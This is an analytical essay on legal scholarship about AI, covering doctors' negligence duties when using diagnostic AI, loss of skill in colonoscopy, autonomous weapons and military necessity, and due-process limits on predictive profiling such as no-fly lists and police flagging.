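The economist Brad DeLong doubted that there was a problem. In Equitable Growth's *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2018), a comment on a draft of the article, he argued that a diagnosis assigns a patient to a category that people have defined, so doctors must stay involved because they decide afterwards whether the diagnosis was correct. He expected trouble only much later, when a system recommended treatments based on past results and could not explain why.

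DeLong is right that somebody has to check, but hospitals may not pay enough people to do it. A missed tumour may take years to become apparent, so the check can come long after other patients have received the same wrong answer. The problem DeLong expected in the distant future is closer now that Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argue for letting AI prescribe without a physician.

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, disputes that a machine's better average record by itself obliges a doctor to use it or follow its advice. She writes about English law, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did (the *Bolam* test) and that opinion withstands logical analysis (*Bolitho*).

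Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use a system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its limits. They have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it. For example, an interface might show which features of a tumour raised the risk score and whether the patient differs from the people in the training data. Once these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the system must give a reason beyond mere unease.

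Berz argues in part that negligence law judges particular decisions, while an average record can hide differences between doctors and between groups of patients. Her point about patients is strong, but her point about doctors is weaker because, as she explains, English law holds doctors to an objective standard, so a poor diagnostician cannot ask for a lower one. An excellent diagnostician has a better claim to depart from the machine, since courts take superior knowledge into account.

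Berz cites Froomkin and colleagues as holding the contrary view, but the disagreement is partly about timing. They expect courts to demand the machine once the evidence is clear, whereas she wants courts to wait until an institution has examined it. Her approach would have helped with fetal monitors, where courts reached verdicts before the evidence was clear. But NICE could endorse an excellent system at any time, and doctors would then come under pressure to conform. Her requirement of an intelligible explanation gives them some protection, but only if the explanation helps them spot errors.

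In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement that gives English lawyers guidance on harm caused by AI. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the statement is not legally binding. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the statement warns that professionals may be negligent if they use AI without understanding it or without overseeing its output. It adds that a radiologist might also be negligent for failing to use a system that is effective at finding tumours, especially if the failure could not withstand logical analysis.

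This supports the first step in Froomkin and colleagues' argument, since a duty to use AI can arise under existing law, but not the later steps, because the taskforce treats human oversight as part of good practice. Clyde & Co also warn that a patient's negligence claim against a doctor may fail if the doctor reasonably relied on a system that turned out to be wrong. A claim against the maker may fail too, because strict product liability in the UK does not clearly cover software on its own.

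### Do doctors lose their skill?

Froomkin and colleagues thought it too early to say whether AI would erode doctors' diagnostic skills. A Polish study published in 2025 suggests that this can happen within months. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

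The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* gives the detection rate with the AI switched on as 25.3%, which is lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI. These systems usually raise detection, so the patients may have been different in the later months, or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the machine's help.

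There is better evidence that AI benefits the patient being examined. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, where AI raised adenoma detection for doctors at every skill level. A patient should therefore want the machine on, even if routine use makes the doctor worse at working without it.

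A loss of skill would also strengthen the legal pressure that Kerr and his co-authors described. Courts compare the machine with doctors, so if doctors get worse, the machine's advantage grows even if the machine doesn't improve. The human review that Froomkin and colleagues want would then be less useful. A hospital that adopts their remedy has reason to make its doctors work on some cases without the machine. These could be old cases with known results, which would put no patient at risk.

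### Military necessity and technology-neutral law

The law of war also contains standards that depend on what is possible. Military necessity permits only the force needed for a legitimate military aim. Armies must also distinguish combatants from civilians and keep incidental harm to civilians in proportion to the military advantage. In *Asleep at the switch?*, a summary of their chapter for *Robot Law*, Kerr and Szilagyi (2019) argue that lethal autonomous weapons would stretch the limit of necessity, acting as a "force multiplier of military necessity". When a disruptive technology makes new things possible, they write, people come to see more things as necessary.

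Kerr and Szilagyi argue that it is not safe to assume the law can be technology-neutral, applying the same rules whatever the weapon, because the same rule can permit more once an army has new machines. Neutral rules are attractive because governments do not have to negotiate a new treaty for every invention.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an arms store in an occupied town. She would probably lose 30 soldiers in a raid, so she leaves the store alone and plans the campaign without destroying it. If machines could carry out the raid, she would lose no soldiers, and her staff may soon list the store among the targets they need to destroy. The town's civilians would then face an attack that would not otherwise have happened, even though the legal test has not changed.

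But better weapons can also make the test of necessity stricter. If a machine could destroy the store with a small charge, bombing the whole street would no longer be necessary. The effect depends on whether armies use the machines in place of heavier weapons or to attack more targets. Kerr and Szilagyi's argument is most convincing about what commanders see as necessary, which matters because commanders make the first judgement and courts review few of their decisions.

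The philosopher Vincent Müller reached the opposite conclusion in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016). He argued that such weapons would probably reduce the overall suffering in war and make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. He also thought they would probably not make war more likely, especially compared with existing remote-controlled weapons.

Müller's case is strongest for a single attack, where a more accurate weapon should kill fewer bystanders. Kerr and Szilagyi are concerned about how many attacks there will be. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each attack but armies more than doubled the number of attacks, total civilian deaths would rise even though Müller was right about each attack.

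Kerr and Szilagyi denied that the adoption of these weapons was inevitable, and Kerr campaigned against it. He raised the subject with the Senate Liberals, and some months later, in November 2017, he and leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote an open letter to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. They asked Canada to support an international ban on weapons that take life without meaningful human control. Acting alone, Canada could restrain its own forces but could not change what other armies regard as necessary.

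Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The group of experts in charge of the talks had until a review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of a possible agreement. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text that most others support. If Kerr and Szilagyi are right, armies that acquire the weapons during these slow talks will plan around them and find them harder to give up.

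## Predictions used to restrict what people may do

Governments and companies use machines to forecast what people will do, and then stop some of them from doing it. Kerr thought this threatened due process, the procedural rights of a person facing an adverse decision, such as notice, a hearing, reasons and appeal.

He made the argument in two texts with nearly the same title. Kerr's *Prediction, Pre-Emption, Presumption* (2013) is a book chapter that starts from a theory of law. It is about the path of law after the "computational turn", the move towards using computers to sort people and predict their behaviour. Kerr and Earle's *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption* (2013) is a shorter essay for Stanford Law Review Online that starts from privacy and big data. Kerr adapted it from the chapter with Jessica Earle, then a student of law and international affairs.

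### Holmes's bad man

The theory comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in *The Path of the Law* (1897) advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man does not care about his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he wants to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes said that prophecies of this were all he meant by "the law". On this view, a duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that anyone who breaks it will have to pay damages.

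Holmes's bad man uses predictions to plan his own life. In iankerr.ca's summary of the chapter, Kerr argues that this model is giving way to one in which machines make predictions about individuals for the benefit of institutions. Mireille Hildebrandt, who co-edited the book containing the chapter, admired this use of Holmes. In Jotwell's *Ian Kerr*, a memorial symposium, she points out that it would have been easier to claim Holmes as a forerunner of law and economics, which studies legal rules with the tools of economics, since he also said that the future belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics".

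But Holmes invented the bad man to separate law from morals, and did not argue that people have a right to foresee what officials will do to them. Kerr needs another reason why the change of standpoint matters, and he and Earle give one in their essay: predictability is essential to any just way of making decisions. The bad man can plan because he can find out the rules, but a traveller can't plan in the same way if she doesn't know whether a one-way ticket will count against her. The airline or the state may then predict her behaviour better while she becomes less able to predict theirs.

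### Three kinds of prediction

Kerr and Earle classify predictions by their purpose and by whose perspective they are made from. A consequential prediction helps a person choose by describing what is likely to follow from an act. A preferential prediction is an estimate of what someone will like, usually made to sell them something. A preemptive prediction helps a state, company or other party restrict what a person may do. Kerr and Earle say the list is not exhaustive.

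| Example | Who uses the prediction, and for what | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer's advice** | A client, to decide whether to go ahead with a deal | Consequential |
| **Song recommendation** | A music service, to sell songs or keep a listener | Preferential |
| **Credit score** | A lender, to refuse a loan or raise its price | Preemptive |
| **Hiring filter** | An employer, to choose which applicants to consider | Preemptive |
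| **No-fly list** | A government, to keep someone off an aircraft | Preemptive |

Whether a prediction is preemptive or consequential depends on how it is used, not on the software that makes it. A credit score is preemptive when a bank uses it to turn down a borrower, but the same score is consequential when an adviser shows it to her and explains that paying off a card would raise it.

The hiring filter is less clearly preemptive, because Kerr and Earle define preemptive predictions as ones that people use *intentionally* to diminish someone's options. An employer with 200 applicants for one job intends to fill it, and 199 will lose out under any method. Kerr and Earle still count data-driven hiring as preemptive, which fits their definition better if it covers anyone who knowingly closes off an option, whatever the motive.

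Advertising can also restrict what people may do. In *Big Data and Due Process* (2013), Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, describe lenders that predict who has poor credit and do not advertise loans to those people, who may never learn that the loans exist. Although to the lender this is a choice of audience, much like choosing whom to show a song, it can have the same effect on a borrower as refusing her a loan, without giving her a refusal to complain about.

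### From presumption to limits

Kerr and Earle connect the spread of preemptive predictions to the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a "risk society", one that reorganises itself in response to risk. Where anyone may be a threat, there is money to be made from forecasting who is. Their case against unrestricted use of these forecasts runs as follows:

1. A preemptive prediction lets an institution act against people without proving that they have done anything.
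2. The people affected often cannot see, understand or answer the assumptions made about them.
3. The presumption of innocence, due process and privacy all limit what institutions may assume about people without evidence tested in their presence.
4. Preemptive predictions therefore need limits, and the people they affect must be able to examine and contest them.

The second premise is easiest to see in lending. Kerr and Earle describe firms that set interest rates using thousands of indicators, including whether an applicant has financially secure friends on Facebook. If an applicant does not know that a firm is considering her friends' finances, she has no reason to explain that she barely knows those friends.

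The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the easiest to dispute. The presumption of innocence governs criminal trials, and no court would hold a bank to it. Kerr and Earle treat it as part of a wider moral claim that it is wise to limit what people may assume about one another. They add that companies owe employees and customers information, a hearing, answers and redress, although no constitution guarantees these. But a bank that presumed every applicant would repay would soon fail. The premise is plausible only if it rules out some assumptions, or some ways of acting on them, and leaves the bank free to make others.

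In *Schrödinger's Robot* (2019), which Eldar Haber reviews in the Jotwell symposium, Kerr later argued that a machine can diminish someone's privacy even when no human looks at the data. The machine doesn't need to be conscious, because it can form reliable beliefs about her and act on them in ways that affect her opportunities. On this view, a traveller turned away at the gate has lost privacy even if no official ever read her file.

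### What data protection leaves out

Kerr and Earle say their concern about big data "is not about the data", and they call their approach a telescope rather than a microscope. Privacy lawyers usually ask whether information identifies a person, whether she consented to its collection, and whether a company kept more than it needed or used it for a new purpose. An institution could comply on every point and still bar her from something because of a forecast.

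Crawford and Schultz give an example of how rules that apply when a company collects data can miss what the company later infers from it. The American retailer Target used purchase records to work out which customers were pregnant and sent them advertisements. Because Target inferred the pregnancies instead of collecting that information from anyone, it had no duty to give the notice or get the consent that collecting it would have required. A customer buying vitamins also could not have known which purchase would reveal her pregnancy.

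### A no-fly list in numbers

The no-fly list is Kerr and Earle's main example of prediction replacing proof. Suppose 1,000,000 people want to fly and ten of them are threats. A test that flags 99% of threats and clears 99% of everyone else will flag about ten threats and about 10,000 harmless people. Only about one in 1,000 people barred from flying would be dangerous, even though the test is right about 99% of travellers.

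A defender of the list could reply that this is an argument for a better test. At 99.999% accuracy, the government would still catch about ten threats but would bar only about ten harmless people. At 100%, it would bar no harmless people. If false alarms were the only problem, better technology would solve it.

Kerr and Earle's objection would still apply after this improvement, because the ten harmless people would still not know why they could not fly and would have no way to clear their names. Officials would also have good reason to disbelieve them, since half the people on the list would be dangerous. Even the ten real threats might not have committed any offence yet. Before such lists existed, Kerr and Earle say, a government needed grounds to believe that a person was committing one.

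It would also be hard to know that the test was so accurate. Once an institution has acted on a prediction, nobody can find out what the person would otherwise have done. Yuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove call this the problem of preemptive intervention, which Hildebrandt explains in Jotwell. A passenger whom the government keeps off a plane cannot prove the test wrong by flying peacefully. To measure false alarms directly, officials would have to let some flagged passengers board, perhaps after a search.

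Kerr had another reason to resist even perfect prevention. In a 2010 chapter on digital locks, which Karen Levy reviews in the same Jotwell symposium, he argued that people become good by choosing to do right when they could do wrong, and that locks that make wrongdoing impossible leave "no room for forgiveness". This argument is a poor reason to let a bomber board a plane, but it is stronger for parolees, who may need some freedom to show that they have changed.

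Greater accuracy weakens part of the case against restricting people based on predictions. A short ban with a prompt hearing, based on a 99.999% accurate test, is much easier to defend than an indefinite ban based on a 99% accurate test. Greater accuracy weakens the demand for a hearing less than it weakens any demand to prohibit the prediction.

### Old predictions and missed attacks

Law relied on prediction long before big data. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, calls criminal law "oversaturated" with it. A judge setting bail estimates whether the accused will flee, and a parole board estimates whether a prisoner will cope outside. Civil judges forecast what an injured person would have earned, and insurers have always charged more to people they expect to claim. If these predictions are acceptable, it is hard to see why using a computer should make them wrong, especially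 if the computer predicts better than the judge.

The best reply is that the older institutions also protect the people whose behaviour they predict. Before a bail hearing, prosecutors have charged the accused with a particular offence. She hears why they think she will flee, and a lawyer can respond. Someone on a secret list has none of these protections. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that prediction is not wrong in itself, which makes Kerr and Earle's fear of a general shift from punishment to prevention harder to apply to any one case.

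Kerr and Earle's test also gives courts something definite to protect when they use software in a hearing. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing if it came with warnings about its limits, even though the company that produced it kept its method secret. *Artificial Administration in Action* describes the decision as an attempt to adapt a bureaucratic tool to the moral judgement that sentencing requires. The defendant could dispute the facts fed into the software but not the weight it gave them, which is only part of a right to contest under Kerr and Earle's test.

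A second objection is that failing to stop a real threat also harms people. If even one of the ten threats would have brought down an airliner, the comparison is between hundreds of deaths and 10,000 missed journeys. Kerr and Earle quote President George W. Bush's 2002 warning against waiting for threats to "fully materialize", but they use it to show how aggressive preemption can become and do not count the lives that preemption might save.

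They could answer that a government can search flagged passengers thoroughly and let them fly if it finds nothing, rather than barring everyone on the list or ignoring it. The 10,000 harmless travellers would then lose perhaps an hour each. Searches would not stop every attacker, since some plots need no weapon that a search can find. But the example shows that how much an institution may do with a prediction should depend on how strong the prediction is.

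The essay sets no precise limit on these uses of prediction. In his summary of the chapter, Kerr admits that it "does not offer concrete solutions" and hopes to inspire research on which predictions should be permissible at all. He had reason to take that question first, because engineers can improve a system without asking whether anyone should use it. *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling* likewise argues that the justification for actuarial methods in criminal law depends on more than whether they work. Still, a lawmaker who agreed with the essay would not know from it whether to ban no-fly lists or only add an appeal process.

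### Notice, a hearing and an impartial judge

Crawford and Schultz, who cite Kerr's chapter, go further towards a procedure. They start with the same source as Kerr and Earle, an article by Judge Henry Friendly listing eleven elements of a fair hearing, and build their proposal around three:

- **Notice.** An employer that used search histories to rank applicants would have to tell them so. Police who forecast crime "hot spots" would have to disclose the records they used and let people check whether they lived or worked in one.
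- **A hearing.** People could examine the data and the logic behind a prediction and correct mistakes. Where the method was secret, a neutral "data arbiter" could examine it for them.
- **An impartial adjudicator.** The arbiter would investigate bias and financial interest, using a record of how the system reached each prediction.

The protection would grow with the seriousness of the decision, with the most for law enforcement and health and the least for advertising. For people who never learn what they missed, such as the borrowers who saw no loan advertisement, Crawford and Schultz prefer audits by public agencies to individual hearings.

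This is more useful to a legislator than Kerr and Earle's essay, but the arbiter would review only the process, not the result. Suppose a barred traveller gets her hearing and learns that the data about her are correct. She still cannot prove that she will not attack a plane next month. Matsumi and Solove call this unfalsifiability. They suggest that predictions should expire and that people should be able to escape the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify. A hearing does little for her unless the law also specifies what the government has to show. Kerr was right that good procedure is not enough without limits on what institutions may presume.

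Secrecy is a further obstacle. Crawford and Schultz draw on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who accepts that state secrets would usually shield a no-fly list from scrutiny. She proposes instead to train officials in the errors automated systems make, test the software regularly and require hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on it. These measures could reduce mistakes, but the traveller still could not answer the case against her.

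### How far the law has come

The European Union's AI Act contains a limit of the kind Kerr wanted. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The rule therefore restricts both what police may presume about a person and the procedures they may use.

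The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because a system that also uses other facts may fall outside it. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, which could include a no-fly list. It regulates credit scoring and hiring software as high-risk but does not ban them. European data-protection law covers some of the remaining cases, and Kerr and Earle's criticism of such rules is too sweeping here. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and where it permits them, it generally lets people demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

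Canada's federal government relies more on procedure. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it, tell people about the automation, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. For the decisions it covers, the directive comes close to Crawford and Schultz's proposal, but it does not bind banks, private employers or city police. American credit law has a different gap. According to *The Scored Society*, it focuses on people's credit history rather than on how firms turn data into scores.

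Recent American policing shows what can happen without such limits. The US Border Patrol uses AI to scan records from licence plate readers, label cars "suspicious" because of their driving patterns and flag them for police to pull over. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how an officer stopped a woman for this reason in September 2025, during her road trip through several states. Cushing (2026), in Techdirt's *predictive policing*, quotes a report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop people "not suspected of any specific crime". Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on AI risk profiling, which it considers discriminatory (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026).

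These stops closely fit Kerr and Earle's first two premises. A driver cannot know which routes look suspicious, and the flag takes the place of evidence that she has done something wrong. If the police find drugs, she will be prosecuted and her lawyer can challenge the stop in court. If they find nothing, a judge is unlikely to examine the prediction unless she sues, so the people whom the system wrongly flags are the least likely to get a hearing.

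One advantage of a roadside search over a flight ban is that it often shows quickly whether the suspicion was justified. The Border Patrol could compare how often flagged drivers and drivers stopped at random turn out to be carrying nothing illegal. That would show whether the software is better than chance, but not whether driving an unusual route should be enough to get someone stopped.
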